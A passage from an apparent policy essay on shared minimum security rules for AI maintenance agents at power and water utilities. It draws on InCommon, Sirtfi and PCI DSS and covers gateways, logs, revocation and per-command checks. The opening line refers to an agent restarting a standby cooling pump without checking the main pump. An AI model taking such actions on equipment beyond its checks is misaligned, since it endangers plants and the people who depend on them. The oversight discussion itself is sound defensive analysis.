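The common minimum rules would not have stopped the agent from restarting the second power company's standby cooling pump in the evening, because approval rules would still be set locally. But with shared definitions, the vendor would have known that the agent had to check the main pump itself.

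### A water utility with no security staff

The small water utility lets the agent read old alarm histories from a server outside the plant network. A gateway using the sector body's settings could check the agent's identity and send the log to a separate machine. The technician could revoke access by disconnecting the server, without affecting the pumps.

The incident contact is harder to provide, because the technician is sometimes asleep or on holiday. A group of utilities could pay for a shared desk staffed at all hours. Its staff would need permission to disconnect the agent without waking the technician. A mistaken disconnection would do very little harm at this utility, but a power company in the middle of an update would have more reason to keep that decision for itself.

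Nobody seems to have measured what such a minimum would cost a utility of this size. Even universities with IT departments gave up on the paperwork for InCommon's Bronze and Silver scheme, so the utility might too. If the minimum required an outside audit every year, the utility would probably stay out. It could safely refuse all agents and keep installing updates by hand, at least until the vendor stopped supporting customers who did that.

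An operator could stay out of the federation and admit an AI agent under a private contract, which is a weakness of the whole scheme. InCommon, the browser makers and the card companies each controlled something that members needed. A new federation for AI access would at first control nothing that members needed. Large power companies could change that by buying only from suppliers that join the federation and refuse to connect to operators below the minimum. Otherwise, a legislature would have to make the minimum binding by law, for water utilities as well as power companies.

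### Whether the minimum becomes a ceiling

Critics of minimum standards say that organisations do only what the standard requires. A manager who hears that the company complies has little reason to pay for more security. The university federations partly support this objection. InCommon could measure directory entries and Sirtfi declarations, so members completed those, and nobody knows how much their security improved. An organisation can also satisfy the checklists that the three systems created and still suffer a breach, as Target did.

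But few universities did more when there was no minimum. The seven applications for Bronze and Silver came from a federation with hundreds of members. InCommon later raised its minimum. According to Wu, the share of services with the top grade for encryption rose from 58% when members began moving to the second version in 2021 to more than 80% by early 2023.

A minimum also doesn't prevent one member from asking another for more. The US National Institutes of Health requires more assurance of users' identities for access to its research services than InCommon requires of all its members. A power company could likewise keep requiring a trust mark for updates. Operators without such demanding partners may well stop at the minimum, though for the water utility even that would improve on an old modem and a shared password.

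### Where the comparison fails

A certificate doesn't do anything by itself, and revoking a false one ends that particular danger if browsers learn of the revocation. A maintenance agent, however, can install the wrong update even with a genuine credential. Minimum rules covering identity, logs, revocation and contacts would help people find out what happened and prevent it from happening again, but a pump might already have run dry by then.

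University accounts are a closer match because their users, like AI agents, choose their own actions. Sirtfi therefore requires users to accept rules of acceptable use. Most students know that breaking the rules can lead to discipline or the loss of their account. An operator would learn very little from an agent's acceptance of the rules. Copies of one agent, unlike a single student, can also work at 40 plants at once and make the same mistake at each.

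A bank can refuse each card purchase, even when the card is genuine, although PCI DSS does not cover this check. The equivalent for an AI agent is a gateway that checks every command. A common minimum for agents that can alter equipment should probably also require such a check, and let each operator set the limits for its own pumps.
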